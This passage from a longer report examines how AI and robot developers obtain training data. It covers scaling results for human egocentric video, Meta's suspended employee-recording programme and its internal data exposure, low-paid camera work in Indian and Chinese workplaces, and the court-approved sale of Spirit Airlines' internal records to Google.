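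This is good evidence for human video as a starting point, but the two datasets also differed in variety. Ma and colleagues selected their human video for its range of objects, skills and places, while the robot data came from existing collections, mostly of scripted tasks in a limited number of settings. They regard variety as the main advantage of human video, and they are probably right. But the experiment doesn't show that an hour of human video from one kitchen is more useful than an hour of teleoperation in the same kitchen.

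### How far more video helps

Zheng and colleagues trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours and measured how well each predicted people's hand movements in videos it hadn't trained on. The average squared error $L$ followed a scaling law, a formula that relates performance to the amount of data:

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln D$$

$D$ is the amount of human video in thousands of hours. Zheng and colleagues define $D$ in hours, but the error would then be negative at 20,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The fit is almost perfect, with an $R^2$ of 0.998. Lower error correlated with a better score on the real robot.

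The researchers see no evidence of diminishing returns, and each doubling of the data does lower the error by the same amount, about 0.002. But the return on each hour falls quickly, because the first doubling took 1,000 more hours of video and the last took 10,000. The formula also can't hold indefinitely. With these rounded figures, it gives an error of zero at about three million hours, so the curve has to flatten before then. The formula therefore doesn't support the estimate by Micro1's vice president that robots need billions of hours.

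Ma and colleagues found a similar curve when they measured errors in predicting a robot's actions, which is closer to what a developer cares about. They fitted the error $L$ to the amount of data $D$ with the formula $L = a - b\ln D$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Increasing the human video from 100 to 5,000 hours cut the error on new tasks from 0.0234 to 0.0204, about 13% for 50 times as much data. Robot data stopped helping on new tasks sooner than human video did.

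*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) tested success rates directly, on a benchmark of simulated two-armed tasks called RoboTwin. With $H$ hours of human video, the success rate $SR$ followed

$$SR = a + b\,\log_{10} H$$

A model trained without human video succeeded 69.5% of the time in the standard setting. Success rose to 71.2% with 100 hours of video and 80.0% with 10,000, a gain of about 4.4 percentage points per tenfold increase between those amounts. With a different training method, success in the standard setting stayed between 87.4% and 89.0% from 100 to 50,000 hours, but kept rising in unfamiliar scenes. Another 10,000 hours of video may therefore add little for a factory that wants one robot to do one job at one bench, but it is more worth paying for if a company wants to sell robots for any kitchen.

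The largest experiment so far is GR00T 2, a world action model that NVIDIA announced in November 2026. According to the company's announcement, *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), NVIDIA has openly released 100,000 hours of human video. By NVIDIA's figures, reported on the Chinese technology site Huxiu in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), the full mixture contained about 403,000 hours of human video, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. Average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% with no human video to 70% with all of it (易, 2026, in the same article and in a second Huxiu article, *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*).

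Twenty points is a real gain, but it took about 20 times as much human video as *EgoScale* used, and "progress" again includes unfinished tasks. NVIDIA ran these tests on tasks it chose. The result also can't show how much the last 100,000 hours added, because it only compares using none of the video with using all of it, and most of the gain could have come early.

### What the camera misses

易 describes a seamstress who wears a camera at a clothing factory. She can feel whether two layers of cloth line up and adjust her pressure, but the video doesn't record what she feels or how hard she presses. A robot that copies the path of her hands could still pucker the seam. In *EgoScale*, some of the robot's failures with water bottles happened because it couldn't keep a stable grip after removing the cap. Researchers are trying to supply the missing touch information. *Ego2Contact* (2026) predicts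 touch from ordinary egocentric video, while *Ego2Real* (2026) uses demonstrations that include touch data.

Cloth, tools and the hand itself also hide fingers from a camera on the forehead. Kareer and colleagues asked the people they filmed to keep their hands in view and gave them small wrist cameras. The extra cameras helped with the dresser and table tasks but made little difference to the spices and eggs tasks. People doing paid work focus on the job rather than the camera angle, so footage of real work may be more authentic but make hands harder to track.

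A robot trained on human video may still need data from its own body. Zheng and colleagues moved their method to a smaller humanoid, the Unitree G1, which has shorter arms and three-fingered hands. Human pretraining raised its success rate by more than 30 percentage points on two tasks, putting a pen in a bin and plates in a rack, but the researchers first had to add some of the G1's own data to the second stage. GR00T 2 can learn some tasks without any robot demonstrations of them. One robot learned to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet it using only human demonstrations of the task. It succeeded 65% of the time, but still needed general movement data from its own body.

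Repetition makes a dataset look larger than it is. The average worker in *Egocentric-100K* contributed about seven hours, roughly one shift, and a shift on an assembly line can consist of the same few movements repeated hundreds of times. Li Zhongyu, a robotics researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong who is otherwise optimistic about human video, told 易 that repeating one clip until it fills 100,000 hours would add hardly any useful information. *EgoScale* describes a related problem, in which models trained on only 1,000 or 2,000 hours improved at first, then stalled or got worse as they fitted too closely to a narrow range of behaviour.

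### Teleoperation, gloves and simulation

In China, an hour of data from portable devices sells for 100 to 300 yuan, according to 易, while an hour of teleoperation sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan, roughly three to five times as much. Ma and colleagues estimate that even a low-cost teleoperation station costs about $20,000, and that all public robot datasets together total about 20,000 hours. One well-known dataset, DROID, took 50 people 12 months to collect 350 hours. Human video still has to be filtered, checked for private material and labeled with estimated hand poses after filming, but computers can do much of that work.

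The price of an hour of data doesn't reliably show how useful it is, though. In Kareer and colleagues' tests, human video was nearly as useful as data from the target robot for sorting eggs and tidying the dresser, but for clearing the table, the robot scored 25% with human data and 65% with robot data. A few minutes of robot data can also greatly improve a model that already has broad training. On 50 tasks new to the robot, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations, 71% with one per task and 95% with five. Those five demonstrations took less than three minutes to record. It therefore makes sense to buy human video for variety and save teleoperation for the last stage of training, as both NVIDIA and Ma and colleagues do.

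Instrumented gloves record finger positions even when the camera can't see them, and they don't require a robot, but somebody has to put them on and work in them. Kareer and colleagues argue that wearable and hand-held capture devices make it difficult to work naturally. Zheng and colleagues used gloves for only about 50 hours of human data, where a close match with the robot mattered most. Hand-held grippers also provide a close match, because the person is using something like the robot's hand. A robot arm running GR00T 2 assembled a toy truck in 60% of attempts after learning the task only from demonstrations made with these grippers.

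Simulation is the cheapest way to get more practice. Docca describes software that trains thousands of simulated robots in parallel and can now model cables as well as cloth, which a shirt-folding robot would need. But a policy can learn habits that work only in the simulator. NVIDIA says simulation also takes a lot of manual engineering, because people have to build the objects and scenes. Human video may reduce that work. NVIDIA has released a tool that turns video of people into simulated robot demonstrations. It has also used human video to train a model that generates footage of what a robot's actions would lead to, according to VentureBeat's *Nvidia releases DreamDojo, a robot world model trained on 44,000 hours*.

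General-purpose AI models have recently become another competitor. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated two-armed tasks, which the company says is better than most models trained specially for robots. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of the tasks in another simulated benchmark, but it took an average of 18.56 seconds to decide on each action, which is too slow to react to a falling object. A small version of GR00T 2 takes about an eighth of a second. NVIDIA has combined the two approaches by having a reasoning model plan and check the work while GR00T 2 moves the arms. Together they assembled each of three kinds of toy in 97 or 98 out of 100 attempts, compared with 71 to 84 for GR00T 2 alone.

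## What happened when Meta recorded its employees' computers?

In April 2026, Meta announced its Model Capability Initiative (MCI) to staff. The programme is the best-documented case of workplace capture, which means recording employees during their normal work to train AI. Meta suspended it about nine weeks later, after finding that everyone at the company could access some of the data.

### Two memos, two purposes

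An AI research scientist at Meta described the tool in a memo on 21 April, according to a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld. It would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites on US employees' computers, and take occasional snapshots of the screen. The scientist wrote that Meta's models were bad at things like choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

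Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had sent a more ambitious memo the day before. He wanted agents to "primarily do the work" while people directed and reviewed them, and to detect when a person had stepped in so that they could do better next time. Bosworth didn't say what data would train the agents, but Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, confirmed that MCI would supply some of it.

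These purposes require different amounts of information. An agent can learn how a dropdown menu works from a screenshot of the menu and the click that followed. To learn which option to choose, it may also need the email that prompted the task and the document the person had open. Bosworth's plan therefore gave Meta a reason to keep the content of people's work as well as their clicks.

Meta could have paid outsiders for demonstrations, as the OpenCUA team did. In 2025 it had spent $14.3 billion on 49% of Scale AI, which collects work data from contractors. Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI and now leads Meta's superintelligence team, had complained in 2024 that there was "no pool of really valuable agent data that's just sitting around anywhere" (Platformer, *The week that Meta employees became training data*). At a company meeting, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the use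 of employees by arguing that models improve by being exposed to skilled people at work (Quartz, 2026). That is plausible, since an engineer's ordinary day includes long, connected tasks that a crowdworker is unlikely to stage for a recording.

The programme covered full-time employees and contingent workers in the United States. A pop-up on their work laptops asked them to enable the tool, which then ran on approved apps, including Gmail, Google Chat, the code editor VS Code and Meta's AI assistant, according to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*. The programme didn't include phones. Meta promised to use the data only for training models, never for performance reviews. It also said it had safeguards for sensitive content, but Stone didn't explain which content they would exclude.

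### No way to opt out

Employees couldn't refuse to be recorded, although the pop-up looked like a request. In the most popular comment under the announcement, an employee asked how to opt out, and Bosworth replied that there was "no option to opt out of this on your work provided laptop". When employees brought up the capture of Gmail, he suggested that they might avoid checking personal email at work. Someone else asked what kind of privacy review the project had passed, and he answered, "the usual kind?" Meta didn't install the tool in Europe, which Platformer attributes to privacy and employment law there.

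That same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 10% of its workforce, or roughly 8,000 people, starting on 20 May, and leave 6,000 vacancies unfilled. Agents trained on the recordings can't have replaced these people, because Meta had planned the cuts before it told most employees about the tool. Amazon and the payments company Block had also made large cuts in the preceding months. But employees had good reason to worry about future cuts, because Meta was already considering more layoffs later in the year and its chief technology officer had just described a company in which agents did most of the work.

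Some employees started a petition to end the programme. According to Common Dreams, Mack Ward, a software engineer, urged colleagues to sign it, writing that "AI is a freight train, but the future is not a foregone conclusion". The petition had more than 1,000 signatures in May and more than 1,500 by early June. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) later gave a count of more than 1,800, while the BBC, cited by GMX (2026), reported nearly 2,000.

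If 8,000 people were a tenth of the workforce, 1,800 signatures would be a little over 2% of it. The share among those being recorded was probably higher, because the tool ran only in the United States. The layoffs may also have discouraged some employees from signing. Those who did sign didn't necessarily oppose the technology. One worker told the BBC that many employees supported improving Meta's AI but objected to how the company had introduced the tracking.

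### Did Meta collect more than it had disclosed?

On 29 May, Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported that the programme was more extensive than Meta had first described. Some of their findings came from Meta documents, and others from an employee who had analysed the tool's log files using Anthropic's Claude.

| Finding | Where it came from | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| The tool drew on more than 200 apps and websites | A list Meta gave to staff | Confirmed the approximate number |
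| It captured emails and messages that people outside the US sent to US colleagues | Meta's written answers to staff questions | Said it had notified non-US employees |
| It also had access to code changes, web addresses, copied text, and when computers slept and woke | The employee's analysis, which others replicated | Called the post's conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" |
| It stored this extra data unencrypted | The same analysis | The same denial |

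The first two findings are well supported. In April, Meta had said that the programme affected only US employees. The tool ran only on those employees' computers, but it also recorded the words of people elsewhere. A colleague in Dublin who emailed someone in California became a bystander, a person who appears in a recording made by or of someone else. Anyone who read the April memo closely could have worked this out, because a snapshot of an inbox shows other people's messages, and a keystroke log of somebody writing an email contains the email. But the memo's examples were dropdown menus, so many employees probably didn't read it that way.

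The claims about copied text and encryption are less certain but probably at least partly right. Other employees repeated the analysis and got the same result. Meta's spokesperson, Dave Arnold, declined to discuss the specific claims. The original post later disappeared, and Arnold wouldn't say whether Meta had removed it. According to the analysis, Meta had attached MCI to its existing data security software, which would explain why a tool for studying clicks had access to so much else.

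Some people working from home complained that the tool had used up their monthly data allowance within days. Records of clicks and key presses take up very little space, so the tool was probably uploading many images or something equally bulky.

Arnold said the programme's focus was how people interact with computers, "not the content on their screens". Meta likewise told Ireland's data protection regulator that neither screen content nor EU employees' data fell within the tool's "primary purpose". Both statements describe what Meta wanted from the recordings, and don't rule out that the tool captured screen content anyway. The employee who analysed the logs thought that so much data could produce an AI that works out for itself which option to choose, where the result belongs and what to do next, which fairly describes what Bosworth had said he wanted.

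Meta also told employees that it would separate the data from details identifying them, and that it therefore couldn't find or delete any one person's records. This separation offers limited protection when the recorded text itself contains many names. Because of it, an employee who had accidentally recorded a bank statement also couldn't ask Meta to remove it.

### Thirty minutes at a time

Meta made some concessions in early June. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that an internal memo let employees pause the tracker for 30 minutes and allowed some to request exemptions. The memo came from Stephane Kasriel, a vice president who oversees AI research. Employees could apply for an exemption if they handled sensitive material, expected bandwidth problems at home or had limited access to power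 while working in the field, according to heise online's *After protests*. Battery life had been another common complaint.

The pause lets employees stop the recording before they open a tax return, but it doesn't help when a colleague unexpectedly sends a message about an illness, and bystanders can't use it. Employees who opposed the programme still wanted Meta to scrap it "entirely, immediately, forever", and one told the BBC that the pause was "just an attempt at damage control".

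In another change that may have mattered more, Meta said in the memo that the system would summarise activity instead of recording the exact words people typed. This would remove a lot of private text but make the data less useful for training. Behaviour cloning needs the actual action, such as typing "invoice-march", and a summary might include only the fact that somebody renamed a file. The loss would be small for teaching an agent to use dropdown menus, but it could be serious for Bosworth's larger aim.

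The memo also said that strict controls limited the raw data to a few engineers.

### The exposure

Just over two weeks later, on 18 June, Meta discovered that these controls weren't working. Kasriel told staff that the company had addressed the problem within four hours. But *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the first fix failed and Meta had to restrict access further. The four hours are counted from the discovery, so they don't show how long the data had been exposed before then.

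A Meta engineer said that anyone inside the company could access databases of MCI data, according to a WIRED report cited by Ticong. An internal document listed the exposed material as full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, and "people & performance data". Meta had promised to keep the recordings out of performance reviews, but that promise was harder to rely on if managers could open them. Employees had also warned that they viewed tax and medical records on their work computers, although nobody has confirmed that such records were exposed.

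Meta rated the incident SEV 2 on a scale from 0 (most severe) to 5 (least severe), according to NDTV's *Meta To Pause Tracking Mouse Movements, Keystrokes Of Employees*. The company had set the permissions on its own data wrongly, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026), and no outsider had broken in. Bosworth, who had assured staff that the data would be "tightly controlled", admitted that the programme had not met the standards set in its privacy review. So Meta had identified at least some of the right protections but failed to apply them.

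On Monday 22 June, Meta suspended MCI while it investigated. A spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said the company had "no indication at this time" that employees had improperly accessed any data. Landymore reports in *Meta’s Program That Spies on Every Employee’s Computer Just Blew Up* that one employee who was angry about the lapse also saw no evidence of malicious access. These statements are somewhat reassuring, but Clayton spoke at the start of the investigation, and seeing no sign of misuse is weaker evidence than checking the access logs and finding none.

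### Did the recordings train a model?

Kasriel said Meta would restart the programme only when it was confident in its data protection. In mid-September, Business Standard, citing Business Insider, described MCI as suspended but not cancelled. Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. This would be a much larger concession than the 30-minute pause, though a voluntary programme would probably lose some of the people whose work Meta most wanted to record.

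Accounts differ on whether Meta ever trained a model on the data, and the question remains open. In April, Roytburg paraphrased a spokesperson as saying that the models were already using such examples, but in the quoted remarks the spokesperson said only that the models need them. The Next Web wrote in June that the tool "feeds the lot into Meta's models". According to Business Standard, Meta hasn't explained how it used the data or whether any of it ended up training a model. The reports that say training happened seem to be repeating the programme's purpose.

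Meta almost certainly had enough data to try. If the tool recorded 10,000 employees for four hours each, it would have collected 40,000 hours of activity, as much as Standard Intelligence used to train its inverse dynamics model. The data would still have needed a lot of filtering, because office workers spend much of the day reading, waiting and switching between windows.

### Other employers

There is little public evidence for the claim Chen Avnery, an adviser on AI governance, made to Common Dreams that "every company is training AI on their employees" and Meta had "just said it out loud". When SpaceX announced its own plan in August 2026, Tech Brew counted it as only the second major technology company to try this, though such a count would leave out companies that record employees quietly.

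SpaceX had bought xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, earlier in the year. Elon Musk told SpaceX employees at a meeting that Grok would train on the "sum total" of the company's information, including their contributions. He said they would "effectively be the parents of the AI" and that it would inherit their thoughts and beliefs. Hong (2026) notes in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* that SpaceX hasn't said which kinds of employee data it will use. Meta's employees, by comparison, had a list of the apps covered. SpaceX's plan may rely mostly on documents, designs and messages it already holds, and Musk didn't mention recording screens. He also didn't say whether employees could opt out.

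Before Meta's programme, xAI told workers to install similar software for a different purpose. In 2025, it gave the people who tutored Grok until 11 July to install Hubstaff, a productivity tracker. According to The Daily Beast, the order included tutors who had only personal computers. After Business Insider asked about it, xAI said those tutors could wait for a company laptop. Measuring productivity is close to what Meta promised not to do with MCI. The tutors were already paid to train an AI, so xAI could use their work for training without recording their screens.

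## Who is paid to film physical work, and on what terms?

Meta's employees received their full salaries while the company recorded them, and they knew it wanted the recordings to train AI. The terms for filming manual work vary far more. A housewife in Chennai earns 250 rupees an hour, a little over two dollars, for videos of her own chores. Tailors near Delhi wore cameras for up to two weeks and received a carton of mango drink.

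### From camera maker to robot developer

易 divides the Chinese industry into three tiers. Equipment makers sell head-mounted cameras, smart glasses and motion-capture gear. Data firms find workplaces, recruit people, hand out the equipment, and clean and label the footage. Robot developers, research institutes and companies that make general AI models buy the result. Some want raw video in bulk, while others want precise hand movements for a particular robot.

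Often more than three parties are involved. Small middlemen take an order, look for a factory or warehouse that will allow filming, and recruit through labour agencies, so an order may pass through several subcontractors before anyone puts on a camera. India has similar chains. Qanat Consulting Services, in Andhra Pradesh, has 2,000 contributors and supplies about a dozen larger data firms, according to Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026). One of those firms is Objectways, which has offices in the southern Indian city of Karur. Many of its employees there spend their days labelling data for a household robot rather than filming, according to The Star's *Where AI is creating jobs for humans* (2026).

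A manager at a Chinese data firm told 易 that the business is labour-intensive, easy to enter and hard to defend against competitors. Firms that can organise more people at lower cost have the advantage, so they have a strong reason to keep pay down. Zheshang Securities, a Chinese broker, expects yearly spending on egocentric video to reach about 103 billion yuan by 2030. But the forecast assumes an enormous rise in demand, and nobody has reliable figures even for today's sales.

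### Cameras in the sewing halls

In early April 2026, a video from an Indian garment factory spread on social media. It showed a few dozen people at sewing machines, at least ten of them with cameras on their heads, according to Arab News' *Viral video sparks worry over Indian workers training their own replacements* (2026). The person filming said in Hindi that everybody had put on the camera and the timer was running. Factory owners in the area denied doing this or knowing about it.

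Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* identified the factory as the Gurugram unit of Pearl Global Industries, a large clothing exporter. The cameras came from Egolab.AI, a start-up that two teenagers founded in January. Build AI, the company behind *Egocentric-100K*, bought Egolab in March. Workers said nobody had asked for their consent, verbally or in writing. Egolab's head of business operations said the company had obtained consent "in our own way" but didn't explain how.

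The workers heard several explanations for the cameras. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026), which the news site openDemocracy first published, draws on interviews with 20 people at Pearl Global and at Pearl Apparel, an unconnected company that tried the same cameras. At Pearl Apparel, human resources staff said that clients would see the quality of the sewing and place more orders, which would lead to pay rises. They also said the footage was for training future workers. A manager there later admitted that senior management hadn't told them the purpose either. The camera teams talked about measuring output and time.

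That last explanation was partly true. In return for the footage, Egolab offered factories a free "labour efficiency report". A sample that Scroll obtained compared the best and worst workers, put average idle time at 2.2 hours a day, and recorded that people had gathered to chat near one of the cameras. Egolab used performance monitoring to attract factories, whereas Meta had promised to keep its recordings out of performance reviews.

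Ankush Yadav, a young tailor at Pearl Apparel, didn't believe the official reasons. He and his friends opened the cameras, put the memory cards into their phones and found three-minute clips of their hands and voices. Egolab says in its documents that it mutes voices and blurs faces in the data it passes on. Both accounts could be true if the muting happens later, but the company would still have collected the conversations.

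Other workers complained of heat and headaches, or kept taking the cameras off to spoil the footage. According to The India Forum, a manager at Pearl Apparel said that "not even one worker wore it all eight hours". During the same period, workers at Pearl Global twice stopped work over wages. Filming ended at both factories after about two weeks. Nobody gave a reason, but the gaps must have made the footage much less useful.

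Egolab's terms may not be unusual. *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, GoodElectronics' summary of a Guardian investigation, reports that factories received money for taking part, while workers said they got nothing extra. The firms collecting the footage argued that factory management had given them permission.

### Ninety dollars a month in Karur

The filming continued after the viral video. NPR reporter Diaa Hadid watched three men hand out cameras and smart glasses at Texworth, a textile factory in Karur, for *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (October 2026). Shoba Kirubakaran, who was packing aprons, said it was the third time someone had told her to wear a camera. She learned from Hadid what it was for. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said. She earns $90 a month, or roughly 40 cents an hour, working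 six days a week from about nine to six.

Objectways collects such footage in Karur and sells it to AI developers. It pays people who film at home much more than Kirubakaran earns. Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, the housewife in Chennai, gets at least five times as much for an hour of slicing mangoes or washing dishes with a phone strapped to her head, and the app alerts her whenever her hands leave the frame. Home filming probably pays more because a data firm has to persuade Sriramyachandra herself, whereas a factory can order its workers to wear a camera.

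Objectways staff also film in mock apartments, where the company changes the wallpaper after several thousand hours to give clients some variety. Rani N., a 21-year-old engineering graduate, records around 90 videos a day of about four minutes each, or about six hours of folding towels and similar chores. She told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Dawn, that the job was "tolerable". Most clients for housework videos are American, so the company also pays people in the United States. An employee told NPR that a robot trained on India's steel plates might grip a ceramic one hard enough to smash it.

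Kava (2026) reports in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* that the American staffing company Instawork told the vendors it recruited that their recordings would train robots. Several vendors also heard that the robots might one day do their jobs. The vendors had no written contract, only a verbal agreement for 300 rupees an hour, five hours a day. Within days the rate fell to 200, and some heard that it had dropped to 100. Instawork said that contributors review the rate before accepting any work, and can withdraw and ask it to delete their data. None of the vendors Kava interviewed knew about the deletion process.

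The tailors received little even compared with the reduced rate of 200 rupees an hour. One worker at Pearl Global said the instructions were to wear the camera from 10 am to 4 pm. Six days of that at the reduced rate would have earned 7,200 rupees, nearly half of the 15,108 rupees a month that one tailor there made before April's pay rise.

### What an hour earns in China

At a Chinese clothing factory described by 易, workers who wear a camera during their normal shift get an extra 10 yuan an hour, well under two dollars. Nearly everyone accepted the offer. The workers don't know where the video goes, and many don't much care.

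JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers, announced a much bigger plan in April 2026 to collect 10 million hours of video within two years from up to 600,000 participants. It designed its own camera, JoyEgoCam, and wants footage from warehouses, shops and homes. If all 600,000 people took part, each would need to contribute only about 17 hours. The plan therefore depends more on recruiting many people than on keeping them for long, which should make the footage more varied. 易 gives no pay rate for JD.com's participants and doesn't say who will own their footage.

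The clearest pay figures come from Mifeng, a data company that grew out of the robot maker AgiBot. Mifeng rents cameras to members of the public and pays them to film assigned tasks. Before the launch, staff mentioned pay of 45 yuan an hour. When 易 tried it in October, the basic rate was 20 yuan per usable hour, with a daily bonus of up to 25 more for people who recorded enough. Renting a camera cost 19 yuan a day during a promotion and about 39 otherwise, with a minimum rental of one week.

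易 spent about half an hour on chores such as wiping a table. Reviewers accepted a little over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan, which wouldn't have covered one day's rent. Somebody who records for longer does better. If $p$ is the rate per usable hour, $r$ the share rejected, $R$ the daily rent and $h$ the hours recorded that day, the contributor keeps this much for each hour of filming:

$$p(1-r) - \frac{R}{h}$$

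Suppose a contributor films for six hours and reviewers reject a quarter of the footage. Those two figures are assumptions, and the rest come from Mifeng's published terms.

| | Basic rate, full rent | Top bonus, promotional rent |
|---|---|---|
| Usable hours | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Pay per usable hour | 20 yuan | 45 yuan |
| Pay for the day | 90 yuan | 202.50 yuan |
| Camera rent | 39 yuan | 19 yuan |
| Left for the contributor | 51 yuan | 183.50 yuan |
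| Per hour of filming | 8.50 yuan | about 30.60 yuan |

At the basic rate, the contributor ends up with less than the supplement factory workers get on top of their normal wages. Time spent setting up the camera or uploading files would lower the figure further.

At the Chinese market price of 100 to 300 yuan an hour, those 4.5 hours could bring in 450 to 1,350 yuan. Much of the difference goes on equipment, recruitment, storage, labelling and checking, and the customer may reject footage that the platform has already paid for. If the customer rejected a third of it, the seller would receive only 300 yuan at the lowest price. After paying a contributor on the top bonus, it would have less than 100 yuan, plus the rent, to cover everything else. At 300 yuan an hour the margin is much larger, and a company that keeps the rights can sell the same video again.

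### Figure and Memories.ai

Figure, an American company that makes humanoid robots, used to buy footage from data firms. *Introducing Index* says these suppliers couldn't deliver enough variety, quality or volume, so the company built its own app, Index. It launched the app publicly in August 2026 after four months of quiet testing. Anyone can film chores at home or tasks at work. Customers can also book a contributor to help in their home or business, though the announcement says that "eventually, a robot will do everything for you."

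By the launch, Figure had paid contributors $15 million and received more than 16 million videos, an average of about 94 cents per upload. That can't be converted into an hourly wage without the average length of a video. Index was taking in 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. At that pace, it would match Micro1's monthly total in less than four days and JD.com's two-year target in about eight months.

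In October, Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, put the total at 37.5 million uploads from 112 countries, 易 reports. This is the company's own count, and not all uploads are usable. Software filters out poor recordings, and analysts look for users trying to fool the filters. The company also discards videos that too closely resemble ones it already has, so a contributor's hundredth video of the same kitchen is much less useful to Figure than the first.

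Memories.ai, a San Francisco start-up founded by two former Meta researchers, collects video to sell. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company pays people through its platform to record tasks with a camera that weighs less than 45 grams and attaches to mounts on the head, chest or wrist. The company counted more than a million hours in the platform's first month of testing and wants more than 10 million by March 2027.

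Memories.ai's contributors know that they are helping to train robots, but they can't find out whose. The company says its customers include robotics developers and three of the top five AI laboratories, and confidentiality agreements prevent it from naming them. Contributors therefore can't choose to film for one laboratory and not another.

### Who ends up with the footage?

It is easier to tell who holds the recordings than who legally owns them.

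| Programme | Who holds the footage | Who uses or buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Egolab, near Delhi | Egolab, now part of Build AI | Egolab's documents name Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Figure |
| Objectways | Objectways | AI developers, mostly American for housework |
| Instawork, Bengaluru | Instawork | Unnamed robotics developers |
| JD.com | Probably JD.com | Unclear |
| Mifeng | Mifeng | Its data partners include a Tencent robotics laboratory |
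| Figure Index | Figure | Figure alone |
| Memories.ai | Memories.ai | Three unnamed AI laboratories and robotics developers |

Egolab's list of buyers comes from its own marketing, so it is weak evidence that any of the three bought footage of the tailors.

The vendors Kava interviewed signed nothing, so they haven't signed away their rights, but they also have no document to help them claim a share. Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Aapti Institute, a Bengaluru research group, told Scroll that workers need collective rights over the data because the effects fall on them as a group. She thinks individual ownership is the wrong starting point, since a robot that learns to sew from thousands of people doesn't harm any one tailor through that tailor's own clip. Collective rights would also suit the economics, because seven hours of one person's sewing is worth little alone, but a factory's combined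 footage is worth a great deal.

### A welcome income or a bad bargain?

Ravi Shankar runs Objectways, which appears to be one of Karur's largest white-collar employers. He says robots should take over some jobs "so humans can go and do better things". He told NPR that his Indian clients want machines for work they can't find people to do, such as tapping rubber trees, dusting remote solar panels and removing the stems from chillies. Manish Agarwal of Humyn Labs, another Indian data firm, imagines a welder in India managing a welding robot in Prague.

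Some contributors are glad of the money. Sriramyachandra asked, "Who else will give you 250 rupees an hour just for doing housework?" She said she might get a robot herself one day. Sushmitha, a tailor with her own shop in the Bengaluru market, told Kava that training a possible replacement "doesn't feel okay", but that she was getting paid for it now.

Clifton Rosario, a vice president of the All India Central Council of Trade Unions, doesn't think her agreement is enough. He argues that street vendors will accept almost any offer of cash because they face rising prices and constant fear of eviction. He says they should at least have written terms. Amarjeet Kaur leads the All India Trade Union Congress, the country's oldest union federation. She told Arab News that it doesn't oppose new technology but wants protection for people's livelihoods. By the federation's count, only 80 million of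 India's 670 million workers have employment protections.

How much the workers could lose depends on whether factories adopt robots. Kapoor, who describes the unexplained factory filming as exploitation, agrees with Shankar that robots will cost more than people in India for some time. Many garment workers are sceptical too, and one at Pearl Global doubted that a robot would ever stitch a coat properly. But Pearl Global sews for foreign brands, and a factory using robots closer to the shops might win orders by avoiding tariffs and weeks of shipping, even if a robot costs more to run than a tailor in Gurugram.

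The complaints about pay and secrecy don't depend on that forecast. Instawork told its vendors what the cameras were for and still found people willing to wear them, so a company can explain the purpose and still collect recordings, though this may be more expensive. The India Forum quotes Sonu Kumar, a tailor at Pearl Global, as saying that he would have preferred not to wear the camera if he had known it was for training a robot.

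## Can a company sell its old workplace records for AI training?

A judge has allowed at least one American company to sell its old workplace records for AI training. Spirit Airlines, a budget carrier, stopped flying on 2 May 2026, and about 17,000 people lost their jobs. On 17 November, a federal bankruptcy judge in New York approved the sale of the airline's internal records to Google for $10 million. When Spirit's staff wrote their emails and chat messages, they had no sign that anyone would train AI on them.

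### Six hundred million messages

Spirit had been in bankruptcy since August 2025 and auctioned the records online a year later. Google opened the bidding at $5 million, according to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*. Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI developers, bid $5.2 million, then offered $7 million if it could take the raw files and remove people's identities itself. Google won with a bid of $10 million, and Mercor became the backup buyer at $7.5 million.

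Spirit's investment banker told the court that privacy had influenced the choice of buyer (Ogunsemowo, 2026, *Google to pay $10M for Spirit Airlines’ de-identified data in bankruptcy sale*). Google had offered from the start to pay an outside firm to remove identifying details. But Google also bid the most, so the auction doesn't show whether Spirit would have accepted less money for better privacy.

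The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) went through the list of assets in the August sale agreement. These are some of the largest items:

| Records | Amount |
|---|---|
| Emails | 100 million from 80,000 accounts, since 2018 |
| Microsoft Teams records | 500 million |
| Files on OneDrive and SharePoint | About 38 million |
| IT support tickets | 667,563 |
| Software | About 30 million lines of code, with the history of changes |
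| Employee records | 175,658 people, since 1986 |
| Payroll records | 3.4 million |
| Crew schedules | 5 million pairings of crews with flights |

The list also included board presentations, litigation files and successive drafts of contracts. It left out 97.5 million customer profiles, recordings of customer calls and requests for disability assistance. But the agreement let Spirit sell other travel and hospitality companies a separate customer list showing how much each traveller spent per year.

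Google says it will use the records to improve its products and AI models. The reported terms restrict how Google handles the data and forbid it from identifying people, but they don't limit which models or products it can use the data for. Google could train an assistant for airline schedulers or a general office agent.

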